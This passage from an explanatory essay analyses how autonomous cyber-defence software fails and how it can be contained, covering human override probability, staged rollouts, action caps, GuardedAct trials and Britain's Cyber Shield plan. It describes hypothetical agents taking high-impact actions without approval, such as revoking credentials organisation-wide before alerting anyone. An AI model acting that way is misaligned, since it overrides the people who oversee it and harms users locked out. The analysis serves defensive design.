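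People still disagree about the many cases where the machine is valuable, the alarm is plausible and the attacker can move within minutes. An article in SecurityWeek argues against removing people from these decisions, because a fully autonomous system acts on its own earlier outputs and few organisations can guarantee the data it receives. The hypothetical filter that kept tightening its own limit went wrong because it acted on its own earlier outputs. But keeping a person involved helps only if that person can do something useful in time.

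### Why a person at the console may not help

One obstacle is the number of requests. Suppose one analyst needs five minutes on average to check whether an action is justified, and so can handle 12 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and checking times vary randomly too, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is

1 / (12 − requests per hour)

At six requests an hour, the average response time is 10 minutes. At ten an hour it is 30 minutes, longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time, and at eleven it is an hour. At twelve or more, the queue never clears. The hospital's detector raises about 1,000 alarms a day, or roughly 42 an hour, and would need at least four such analysts on duty day and night. A common-mode error would be far worse, since thousands of requests would arrive at once. In practice, security teams respond to such loads by ignoring alarms.

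Accurate software creates a different problem, because its reviewers have little reason to check it. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, checking 1,000 requests at about five minutes each takes 83 hours and finds ten mistakes at most. An analyst who approved every request unread would still be right 99 per cent of the time and would finish much faster. Ferguson calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability" rather than oversight.

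Reviewing fewer actions may therefore catch more mistakes. In the earlier example, 10 of a product's 1,000 containments were mistakes, and 8 of those 10 were among its 20 containments of login servers. An analyst could check those 20 in 100 minutes and give each one full attention. This is the best argument for Aubley's rule of requiring approval only for high-value systems.

In the Swedish cyber-range experiment, people caused far less disruption than the automated defenders, but they were making their own decisions over two hours, not approving decisions that software had already made. The results therefore don't show how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Supervision may be harder, especially when the software gives a plausible reason with each request. An analyst asked to isolate the radiology server, for example, would be told accurately that it had contacted 60 machines in an hour.

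Diagnosis also takes longer when a mistake resembles an attack. In November 2025, Cloudflare's team suspected a flood of hostile traffic because the fault in their own system kept coming and going. At the hospital, machines that lost contact with the login server would send repeated password requests, much as an intruder guessing passwords would. A technician who mistook this for an attack might isolate more machines.

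Waiting is worth less if some errors never become visible. Suppose that in the slow-attack example 40 per cent of mistakes keep looking like attacks no matter how long anyone waits. The best delay then falls from 16 minutes to 11, because waiting reveals fewer mistakes, and the expected loss rises from 26 to 41. An attacker who plants false evidence would try to increase the share of mistakes that stay hidden.

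Speed makes errors harder to spot. The NCSC warns that AI agents can move faster than people can follow, Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. By the time the technician has opened the log of the first isolation, the software may have made ten more decisions, some based on the effects of the first.

People can't act on a correct diagnosis if the tools they need have failed, as they did for McAfee in 2010 and for many Cloudflare customers in November 2025. The hospital would have the same problem if its software isolated the login server and the technician needed that server to open the security console.

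### Measuring whether anyone could have stepped in

An organisation can state that people supervise its software without knowing how often they could stop it. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose measuring this directly. They define an intervention probability:

P = Pr[qualified override within τ]

Here τ is a time limit the organisation sets in advance. An override is qualified only if the person making it has the understanding and authority to do so. The probability depends on the moment and on how much freedom the software has. Kang and colleagues distinguish four levels of freedom: the software only advises, it takes actions that staff can quickly reverse, it takes high-impact actions that are reviewed afterwards, or someone has halted it.

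They would estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alarms, tests of the override controls, and on-call rotas. They also suggest requiring that 95 per cent of overrides arrive within the time limit, and that two people approve the most serious actions. The 95 per cent test ignores the slowest one in twenty overrides, which are likely to include those needed when a failure stops the whole hospital.

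The time limit for a human override should depend on how soon harm would occur. If the emergency department can manage without new scans for 15 minutes, an override after 40 minutes is too late for the radiology server, though it might be adequate for a machine in the finance office.

An invented calculation shows how the probability can collapse when the hospital most needs it. Suppose the on-call technician receives the alert 95 per cent of the time, then reaches a correct diagnosis within the limit 80 per cent of the time, and the override command then gets through 90 per cent of the time. The probability of an override is

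0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68

or 68 per cent. But if the software has isolated the login server, the command might get through only 20 per cent of the time. The probability then falls to 15 per cent, even if the technician is just as alert and just as well trained. An average over all incidents would hide this, because most incidents involve machines that nobody needs in order to issue an override.

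The probability also changes when the software should act. Isolating the login server by mistake cost 200 units in the earlier example, and a justified isolation avoided a loss of 20, so the software needed to be 91 per cent sure. Suppose a timely override cuts the cost of the mistake to 20 units. With override probability P, the expected cost of a mistake is

20P + 200(1 − P)

At 68 per cent that comes to 77 units, and the software needs to be only 79 per cent sure before isolating a machine. At 15 per cent it comes to 173 units, and the software needs to be 90 per cent sure. A hospital that used its average of 68 per cent for every machine would let the software isolate the login server on too little evidence. The calculation leaves out the risk that someone overrides an action that was stopping a real attack.

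Kang and colleagues have not measured the override probability in a working security centre. They apply their framework to two invented failures. In the one similar to the hospital's, an agent mistakes an approved bulk migration for ransomware and isolates an important server. The override and the rollback both pass the example audit, but the action itself fails because the agent had no information about the migration. Customers still lose the service for a time. A high override probability limits how long a mistake lasts, but it can't undo the harm done before the override.

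Drills could supply the missing measurements, but showing that staff are very likely to succeed would take many of them. If staff succeed in 20 drills out of 20, the true probability of success could still be as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it is at least 99 per cent would take about 300 drills without a failure. The conditions matter as much as the number, because a drill on a weekday afternoon, with the network running and the staff expecting it, shows very little about whether a technician woken at two in the morning would succeed when unable to log in.

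## Limits that contain errors, and what they cost in speed

An autonomous defence needs limits that hold without anyone's help, because a technician woken at night may be unable to log in. These limits are meant to reduce the blast radius, the share of a system that one error can reach before someone or something stops it. Most of them also slow the response to a real attack, and an attacker who knows about a limit can often exploit it.

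### Releasing rules in stages

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a small share of machines and widen the release only if those machines stay healthy. This can stop a bad rule before it is copied to the remaining machines and becomes a common-mode error.

Suppose a bad rule disables every machine it reaches, and the hospital group takes 30 minutes to notice and withdraw it. If the group sends the rule to all 10,000 machines at once, it loses 300,000 machine-minutes. If it sends the rule to 1 per cent of them first, it loses 3,000. Most rules are good, however, and holding back a needed one for the same 30 minutes leaves the other 9,900 machines exposed for a total of 297,000 machine-minutes.

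A minute of exposure usually does far less harm than a minute of outage, because attackers rarely strike in any given half-hour. Let q be the probability that the rule is bad, h the harm a bad rule does per machine-minute, and e the average harm per machine-minute of going without a good one. Staging is better when

qh > (1 − q)e

With q at 1 in 1,000 and h at 1, staging prevents 297 units of harm on average. If e is 0.0001, staging adds about 30 units, so it is clearly worthwhile. If a worm is already spreading and e is 0.05, staging adds about 14,800 units, and the hospital should send the rule everywhere at once. Emergency rules are therefore the most likely to skip the stages, although engineers have had the least time to test them. Even with the worm spreading, skipping the stages is right only if the chance of a bad rule is below about 5 per cent.

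The first stage also has to include machines that would reveal the fault. If 5 per cent of the hospital's machines run the program that prints drug labels, a random 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. But if the rule harms only the group's ten login servers, a random 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. A hospital that always starts with its least important machines would never catch this fault in the first stage.

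Some faults appear only after a stage has ended. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes one on Microsoft's Azure cloud that engineers detected more than 32 hours after a deployment. A worse case occurred on 29 October 2025 at Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A faulty configuration passed every health check as it spread worldwide because the crash it caused came later, during a clean-up task. By then, the rollout had also replaced the "last known good" copy, kept for emergencies, with the faulty version (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*).

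People can also bypass the stages. Twenty days earlier, Front Door's protection system had blocked a different set of bad data, but engineers bypassed the system while cleaning up the data by hand and caused an outage, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft's *Azure status history* lists a repair for a related problem, in which paused updates could resume across large numbers of network gateways at once instead of in stages.

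After the October outages, Microsoft added stages to the rollout of changes to Front Door and lengthened the waits between them. A customer's change, which had taken 5 to 10 minutes to reach the whole network, now took about 45. A follow-up paper, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that Microsoft had cut this to about 20 minutes by March 2026 and was aiming for 15.

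Part of the improvement came from a component called Food Taster. Each server runs a separate process that handles no customer traffic and loads every new configuration first. If that process crashes, the server keeps its old configuration. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent a deliberately faulty configuration, and the system halted the update within about 5 seconds without affecting customers. This is much faster than waiting for complaints, but the check catches only changes that fail to load or crash the software. It would miss a rule that blocked the drug-label program, because that rule would load without error.

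An attacker can exploit a staged rollout by attacking machines that have not yet received a new rule. Front Door's updates to attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses take more than 12 hours to pass through their stages, while the fastest attackers in CrowdStrike's figures exploited a published flaw within 35 minutes. Cloudflare updates the least critical parts of Workers, its service for running customers' programs, first and the most critical parts more slowly. A hospital that released security rules in the same order would protect its most important machines from faulty rules, but those machines would also be the last to receive rules that work.

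### Capping the number and length of actions

A cap on enforcement actions per hour or per day limits the damage even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. In the earlier comparison, a cap of 30 isolations a day would reduce the number of machines wrongly isolated on product B's one disastrous day from 10,000 to 30. Product A, which made about ten independent mistakes a day, would almost never reach the cap through mistakes alone.

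The cap slows the response to a real attack that requires more than 30 isolations. A worm spreading at Slammer's speed would infect its thirtieth machine after about 42 seconds, and software that had reached its cap could then only alert staff. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose by setting off 30 alarms on unimportant laptops before attacking a server. Separate caps for laptops and servers would make this harder.

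Amazon Web Services (AWS) decided to cap automatic removals of server capacity after its October 2025 outage, during which software took healthy servers out of service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The software removed them, then restored them when they passed the next check. This extra work slowed the checks, which led the software to remove still more capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not switch off the automatic removals until 9:36. AWS then began work on a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

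Another approach is to let the software act but limit how long the action lasts. If the software isolates the radiology server at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until 7 a.m., the hospital loses the server for five hours. If the isolation expires after 30 minutes, the server is back at 2:30. Shorter isolations also give other machines less time to search for replacements and trigger their own alarms.

However, the archive transfer would resume as soon as the isolation expired, and the detector would isolate the server again. An expiry therefore helps only if renewal requires fresh evidence or a person's approval. Neither condition slows the first response to an attack, but an intruder who knows the expiry time can wait for it. At night, those 30 minutes may also pass without anyone investigating.

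Expiry also assumes that the action is easy to undo, and researchers disagree about which actions are. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research system for security centres that lets software take reversible actions alone but requires human approval for irreversible ones. It classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible. Kang and colleagues cite quarantining a machine as an action that staff can reverse within minutes. Both views make sense for the radiology server, because a technician can reconnect it with a command but cannot undo a delayed diagnosis.

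Ghanem adds a time limit to the reversibility test, requiring that staff be able to undo the action within a time the organisation can tolerate. An accountable person decides in advance which actions pass and sets their bounds, and the software may then take them at machine speed. Any other action needs approval, and the software can't take it even when there is no time to wait. The software can therefore respond quickly with pre-approved actions, but it has no automatic response to some fast attacks.

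### More evidence and a list of exceptions

Requiring two independent signals prevents a single wrong judgment from triggering an enforcement action. This greatly improves precision but misses more attacks. If two detectors each catch 90 per cent of attacks independently, only 81 per cent of attacks are caught by both, so the share missed rises from 10 to 19 per cent. An intruder who can silence one detector can also stop the software from acting.

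The delay depends on where the second signal comes from. Software can fetch it in seconds if it is already in another system's records, but if the software has to wait for the attacker's next step, that step may do the damage. SENTINEL-RL can't reach a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources, and its median time from first warning to recommendation is 6.3 seconds. But the stages that Vallabhaneni and colleagues list add up to 6.3 seconds without any time for querying those outside sources, so the true figure could be higher.

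A protected list exempts critical machines from automatic action. This breaks the dependence link, because a mistake can't take down the login server that 9,000 other machines need. Microsoft's customers can exempt machines, accounts and network addresses, but *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* warns that exemptions make the product less effective against sophisticated attacks. An intruder who learns what is on the list knows where the software will not act. Exempting a range of addresses is riskier still, because it may include unmanaged devices, which Microsoft calls easy targets for attackers moving through a network.

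Under the action rule, putting a machine on the list raises its threshold for action above 100 per cent certainty, so the software never acts on it. For a login server, this is a small increase from the 91 per cent threshold that applies if isolation would avoid 20 units of harm, but a large increase from the 9 per cent threshold that applies if it would avoid 2,000.

Microsoft's software also treats a machine's importance as a reason to act sooner. Microsoft reports that in 40 per cent of the incidents where this feature came into play, the software disrupted attacks on high-value machines several days earlier, and that in another 40 per cent it acted on signals that would otherwise have been too weak. Those percentages cover only the benefits. Acting on weaker signals should also produce more mistakes on the machines where mistakes do the most harm.

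A more flexible rule would check whether another machine can take over before isolating one. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes network-repair software that checks for spare capacity, and for other work under way that could add to the harm, before it takes a device out of service. The software blocks any action whose blast radius exceeds a set limit and refers the decision to a person. At the hospital, such software could isolate one of two lookup servers but not the last one working. The check needs an accurate map of which systems depend on which. An attacker could also defeat it by disabling the spare server first, because the software would then block the isolation of the infected one.

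A frozen reference baseline is a saved copy of normal activity that the software does not update. It helps at the learning stage, where slow poisoning can shift a baseline that updates itself, because the saved copy stays fixed for comparison. It would also reveal the error in the hypothetical filter that learned only from the traffic it let through. That filter's limit fell by 12 per cent the first time the filter re-estimated it. If the software had stopped learning whenever the limit moved more than 10 per cent from the saved value, it would have kept blocking 4.6 per cent of legitimate traffic instead of nearly 15 per cent.

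As the network changes, the saved copy describes normal activity less accurately, so it works better as a check on the live baseline than as a replacement. When the two differ, someone has to decide whether the network has changed legitimately, which delays adaptation. If an intruder was already active when staff saved the copy, the copy will also make that intrusion look normal. Sharma and colleagues use a related check on software tools in telephone networks, comparing a tool's recommendations with a range that the operator has approved. A tool whose recommendations fall too far outside that range has to go through a monitored period before it is fully trusted again.

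### Shutting off, and failing safely

Automatic shut-off stops or reverses a change when measures of the system's health get worse. It can save time because it replaces part of the late human response. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. A security product that has isolated the radiology server may report that all its own components are healthy. The useful measure would be whether scans are reaching the emergency department. An attacker could also cause errors while a new rule is being released so that the system withdraws it. This attack is hypothetical, but ordinary faults can already mislead such systems. Li and colleagues show a case in which faults surged around an Azure update because of defective firmware, not the update.

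Engineers must also decide what happens when the defence breaks. Software can fail open and let everything through, fail closed and block everything, or fail stale and keep using the last version that worked. The hospital might want the filter on its public website to fail open, since the worst likely result is some unwanted traffic. Its remote-access gateway should probably fail closed, unless surgeons need it for urgent work.

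Each choice gives an attacker a different reason to crash the defence. If it fails open, a crash lets the attacker in; if it fails closed, a crash causes an outage; and if it fails stale, a crash prevents the newest rules from taking effect. Failing stale is often the best compromise, but the saved version can be faulty, as it was in the October failure at Front Door. Microsoft has since moved some of its critical services to a separate set of servers that run on a day-old configuration. This leaves a day to notice a fault before it reaches those servers, but it also delays the latest changes by a day.

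None of these choices helps if the software doesn't detect the failure. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. In October 2025, the system instead returned invalid responses, and the site shut out legitimate customers. The false zeros from Cloudflare's old proxy caused a similar problem the following month.

### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" programme

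Cloudflare combined several of these limits after its outages of November and December 2025. Its plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that the company already released new software in stages, first to employees' traffic and then to free customers, but didn't do this for configuration changes. It had wanted those changes to spread quickly so that its defences could keep up with attackers, but concluded that near-instant release was "rarely necessary".

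Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had completed the programme. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results, and automatically reverses the change if the results are bad. It can handle a data file like the one that failed in November or a control switch like the one that failed in December. Most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

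If new data is unreadable, the software now keeps the last version that worked. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed, as engineers have decided for each case. Cloudflare says that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible for an oversized file, which software can easily reject. A file that loaded normally but scored human visitors as bots would be harder to stop. The fallback would not start, so containment would depend on whether the health measures counted wrongly blocked visitors.

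During both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls had kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, and only a handful of people had emergency access. The programme therefore added backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026. This should make a timely override more likely, although Cloudflare gives no timings from the drill. Wider emergency access also gives intruders more valuable accounts to steal.

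The reforms caused an outage before Cloudflare had finished them. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that traffic for them should come to its network. Staff had been removing prefixes by hand when customers asked. The programme aimed to replace risky manual steps with safer automation, so engineers wrote a task to regularly find and delete the prefixes awaiting deletion.

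*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a task whose request named the "pending deletion" filter but left its value blank. The server ignored the blank filter and returned every customer prefix, and the task treated them all as ready for deletion. It started at 17:56 UTC and went through the list gradually, so it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes when an engineer stopped it at 18:46.

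That is an average of 22 prefixes a minute. A cap of 50 an hour would have stopped the task in less than three minutes, long before Cloudflare's engineers became involved at 18:13. Cloudflare had automated the deletions before its planned system for gradual release and quick rollback was in use, so changes to this database still took effect immediately. Its tests had covered deletions that customers requested, but not a task that made deletions by itself.

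How easily a prefix could be restored depended on what else had been lost with it. Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes at around 20:20, and some customers had already restored their own through the dashboard. Another 300 or so had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, so their owners could not restore them through the dashboard. Engineers had to send those settings to every machine on the edge of the network, which took until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the incident at 6 hours and 7 minutes, though their timeline suggests about an hour less.

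A Cloudflare task acted on legitimate customers because it used a wrong list. The task had the same combination of authority and speed as an autonomous defence, although no security detector was involved and nobody's activity looked like an attack. Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker to stop changes that are too fast or too broad.

### Defining where the software may act

SecODD, which Kang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, sets limits according to the situation as well as the action. It borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may be allowed to drive themselves only on certain roads or in certain weather. For a cyber defence, the boundary is a set of permitted combinations:

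permitted actions ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses

The symbol ⊆ means that the organisation may permit only some of the possible combinations. Kang and colleagues give an example for a company's security centre.

| Dimension | Within the software's authority | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Machines not in live use, test accounts | Live administrative roles, services that customers use |
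| Time window | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments, change freezes |
| Data sensitivity | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy for several organisations |

The radiology server would fall outside the boundary on three counts, because it is in live use, holds patients' scans and is being migrated. The software would not have isolated it, but the same boundary would also stop the software from isolating the server during a real ransomware attack. SecODD therefore allows temporary exceptions. The software could be permitted to isolate a live machine if there is strong evidence of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the system's components are trustworthy.

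The boundary works alongside SecODD's four control states, which set how freely the software can act and range from advice only to a halt in which it keeps minimal powers. Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can move the software from one state to another. For example, if information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the software can only advise.

Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that mistakes an approved migration for ransomware. They propose limiting the agent to advice when it lacks information about planned changes, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. A surge in disk activity would be a poor second sign because a migration causes that too.

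In their other hypothetical failure, maintenance leaves a server's clock slightly wrong. Time-based login codes stop working, and the agent treats the burst of failures as an attacker trying stolen passwords. It revokes credentials across the whole organisation and alerts a person only afterwards. Nobody had given the agent a maintenance signal, tested it with a wrong clock or capped the number of accounts it could lock. Kang and colleagues would stop the software from revoking credentials on this scale by itself and require two people to approve it. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent would either be limited to giving advice or halt, and staff could use milder measures such as slowing login attempts or asking users for extra proof of identity.

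These boundaries would take a lot of work to maintain. An organisation with ten types of asset, four time windows, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses would have 840 combinations to consider. Attackers could also exploit the boundaries. An intruder could strike during maintenance, when the software has the least authority, or forge a maintenance signal to reduce its authority. Faked signs of severe ransomware might instead give the software permission to isolate a live server.

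Researchers have tested SecODD only on paper. The passes and failures in the two scenarios follow from Kang and colleagues' assumptions. No security centre has measured whether the boundaries prevent outages.

### Which limits have measured benefits

Staged rollout with automatic shut-off has the best evidence from a working system. Gandalf, the Azure monitoring system that Li and colleagues describe, compares faults across the cloud with the updates under way and stops any update that appears responsible. Over eight months, it caught 155 critical failures early in updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and no bad update of that kind caused a major outage. Its precision was 92.4 per cent, which would imply about 13 needless stops. Microsoft reported these figures itself, without a comparison group, and later failures at Front Door, another Microsoft service, show that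 this success did not extend to all of the company's services. More than 20 per cent of Azure's rollouts took at least 1,000 minutes, almost 17 hours, so a needless stop could further delay an already slow security fix.

The closest thing to a controlled test of limits on individual actions comes from software repair. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) present their tool GuardedAct, which has a language model propose repairs and tries each one on a simplified copy of the system. It carries out the repairs that seem safe to reverse and refers the rest to a person. They caused each of five kinds of fault 100 times in a test application.

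| Method | Trials that recovered (per cent) | Healthy services harmed (per cent) | Average recovery time (seconds) | Actions referred to a person (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0 | 25.6 | 59.6 | 0 |
| Fixed written rules | 66.0 | 19.8 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Model limited to five types of action | 78.0 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 0 |
| GuardedAct | 87.4 | 5.2 | 61.4 | 35 |

Restricting the model to five types of action cut the harm to healthy services by almost half. The trial run and the safety check cut it by a further 63 per cent and added about 8 seconds per action. However, the average recovery time seems too short to include real people reviewing 35 per cent of the actions. At the hospital, 35 per cent of 1,000 daily alarms would mean about 15 review requests an hour, more than one analyst can handle.

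The safety check also has a weakness in its formula, which gives each action a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax)(1 − r)

B is the action's estimated blast radius, Bmax is the largest among the actions proposed for that incident, and r measures how easily staff can reverse that type of action. GuardedAct acts without approval if the score is at least 0.6. Restarting a service has an r of 0.10. If a restart is the only proposal, B equals Bmax and the score is 0.10, so a person has to approve it. But if the model also proposes an action with a blast radius two and a half times as large, the same restart scores 0.64 and goes ahead without approval, even though it is no safer than before.

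Raising the required score from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the rate of harm from 12 per cent to less than 2 per cent. It also reduced recoveries from 94 to 65 per cent and raised the share of actions sent to people from 5 to 80 per cent. This is a rare measurement of both sides of the trade-off, although the test involved repairing faults on a small test system with no attacker.

The case for the other limits rests mostly on arithmetic and engineering judgment. A cap of 30 isolations keeps mistaken isolations to 30, and an expiry shortens them. How much these limits hinder the defence is less certain, because that depends on how often a real attack would need a thirty-first isolation or outlast the expiry. The same uncertainty applies to protected lists, frozen baselines and the choice of how to fail. Vallabhaneni and colleagues found that SENTINEL-RL detects attacks with a precision of 91 per cent,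 but did not test it with and without its two-source rule. An experiment like the Swedish one could measure these effects by running the same defender with and without each limit, against an attacker who knows the limit is there.

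## How large a failure could become across organisations and countries

If the hospital group's defence software shuts down the group's network, ambulances can take patients to other organisations' hospitals, unless the same mistake has closed those too. A local outage would become a catastrophe only if many organisations failed together and could neither provide essential services by hand nor recover quickly.

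### One supplier behind many organisations

Suppose ten equally busy hospitals serve a region, and each can treat 20 per cent more patients than usual. If a share s of the hospitals closes, the others can take over the work only if

s ≤ m / (1 + m)

where m is the spare capacity. With m at 20 per cent, s can be at most one sixth, so the region can cope with losing one hospital but not two.

Suppose a region has ten hospitals, and each security supplier makes one mistake a year that closes all its customers for a day. If each hospital uses a different supplier, two or more will close on the same day about once in eight years. If they all use one supplier, all ten will close together once a year. The region loses ten hospital-days a year in both cases. Two suppliers with five hospitals each would still be too few, because on two days a year the five open hospitals would have to treat twice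 their usual number of patients.

An outage in Canada in July 2022 shows how a failure at a shared supplier can spread, although no security system caused it. A configuration error at the telecoms company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers. Debit payments through the Interac network also failed across the country because Interac depended on Rogers.

Products from different vendors can make the same mistake on the same day if they query the same language model or read the same list of malicious addresses. *CYBERUK 2026* (2026), a personal blog post, warns that British policy risks greater dependence on a few large firms and frontier AI providers. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a British minister who objected to relying entirely on technology built overseas. Building it in Britain would reduce dependence on foreign companies,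 but a British product that everyone used would still be a single point of failure.

### One false judgment, widely shared

Organisations also share threat data, such as lists of addresses that attackers use. On 31 January 2009, someone at Google accidentally added a bare "/" to the company's list of harmful websites. The entry matched every web address, so Google's search engine warned users that every result might harm their computer. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, wrote that the problem lasted about 40 minutes for any one user. People could still reach a site by typing its address, but a firewall that automatically blocked everything on the list would have prevented that.

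Sharing verdicts can make weak evidence look strong. In the earlier example, a second, independent alarm raised the probability of an attack from about 0.9 per cent to almost 99 per cent. Suppose hospital A's detector wrongly flags the address of a software supplier. Hospital B flags the address only because A did, and both send their verdicts to hospital C. If C's software counts these as two independent alarms, it will rate an attack as almost certain when one is still very unlikely. Recording where each verdict originated would prevent this. So would sharing the evidence instead of the verdict, though a hospital's logs may contain patient information.

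### Working without computers

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service, switched off all its IT systems to contain a ransomware attack on 14 May 2021. Staff therefore also lost systems that the attackers had not encrypted. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) describes staff going back to pen and paper. The HSE took more than four months to decrypt all its servers.

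That attack was real and people decided on the shutdown, so it shows how heavily a national service depends on its computers, but not how long the disruption from a false alarm would last. Mistaken isolations usually leave the data intact, so recovery should be faster. Paper can replace computers for some tasks, such as recording a patient's details, but not for others, such as reading a digital scan.

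Recovery slows down when many organisations need the same specialists. If outside experts could repair ten organisations at a time, and each repair took two days, the last of 500 organisations would be back after 100 days. An organisation's recovery plan may not allow for this delay, because its staff probably assumed they would get help immediately.

### What the documented losses support

The CrowdStrike outage is the best guide to how much harm one fault in security software can do. Parametrix, a company that models technology risks for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had direct losses of $5.4 billion. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reported disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals that could be measured. CrowdStrike disputed the study, partly because the researchers had not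 checked whether those hospitals used its software.

For comparison, a White House assessment estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Unlike a mistaken isolation, NotPetya was designed to destroy data.

Microsoft said the CrowdStrike update affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Multiplying the losses by 100 would not give a sound estimate of the worst case, because many of the other machines are home computers, whose failure would cost far less. But losses could also grow faster than the number of machines, for example if hospitals could no longer cover for one another. The record therefore supports an estimate of several billion dollars for a shared fault in security software, but gives no reliable maximum.

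There is less evidence about failures caused by false judgments. The largest documented case of security software acting against legitimate files is McAfee's in 2010, and the number of machines affected is uncertain. No one has published a loss figure for a failure caused by a system learning the wrong baseline of normal activity.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain plans to connect defensive agents across the country. In May 2026, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, announced a blueprint for the system, later called Cyber Shield. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ wanted it operating within five years in sectors including energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. The NCSC published more detail in July but gave no timetable, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous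 AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

Under the plan, "red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them. The organisations that own the systems would control the agents. The agents would be federated, meaning separately controlled agents could cooperate over secure links. Some would run operations at national level on the UK's behalf.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists the functions the system would need. Two of them would directly affect the size of a failure. Agents would share information between organisations in real time to detect and contain intruders, and automated workflows would block malicious domains and networks across the country. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC says some functions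 need significant progress in research.

The expected benefit is that an attack on one organisation would protect the rest. The attacker who broke into a series of Argentine healthcare organisations might have had much less success if the first victim's agent had warned the others within minutes. The NCSC also expects the programme to help economic growth.

The government has since funded it. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the government allocated £60 million in October, including a £25 million challenge fund for British companies. Another £70 million went to a separate centre for finding exposed and vulnerable systems. These add up to the £130 million that Galbraith discusses in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (2026). Galbraith thinks success will depend on execution as well as technology.

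Practitioners welcomed Cyber Shield's aim but doubted that organisations were ready. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio says old equipment and slow patching would keep defences from working at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone would act on the weaknesses the agents found. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says most victims fall to weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad configuration rather than sophisticated AI. Pete Luban of AttackIQ expects the hardest part to be getting government and industry to share intelligence that others can trust and use.

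All four work for companies that sell security products or services, but their doubts don't obviously favour their own products. The NCSC's July assessment gave Jepson some support, because the agency had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks covering every stage of an intrusion in real systems (SecurityWeek, *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge*, 2026).

None of the four directly discusses a false judgment spreading from one organisation to another. Adjei comes closest, warning that without good data and governance the system could amplify existing weaknesses. Some features of the design would limit such a failure, particularly the organisations' control of their own agents and the plan to test before expanding. Other features would make it larger. Teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* describes approved, standardised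 tools for organisations across the country to adopt. Standard tools are easier to test, but a fault that testing missed would be present in every organisation using the same tool.

The harm from a mistaken national block would depend heavily on whether organisations could refuse it, which the published plans leave open. If every hospital had to apply the block immediately, a mistaken block on a shared software supplier would affect them all. Letting each hospital first check the address against its own list of essential services would help some avoid the mistake, but would give a real attack longer to spread.

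### When one country's defence affects another

In 2008, a block intended for one country disrupted YouTube worldwide. On 24 February, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block the site. Pakistan Telecom did this by announcing that traffic for some of YouTube's addresses should come to its own network. Its international carrier passed the announcement on, and networks around the world began sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. *YouTube Hijacking* (2008), by RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reports that the carrier withdrew the routes after a little over two hours. People ordered this block as censorship, but an automated defence that rerouted traffic in the same way could make the same mistake.

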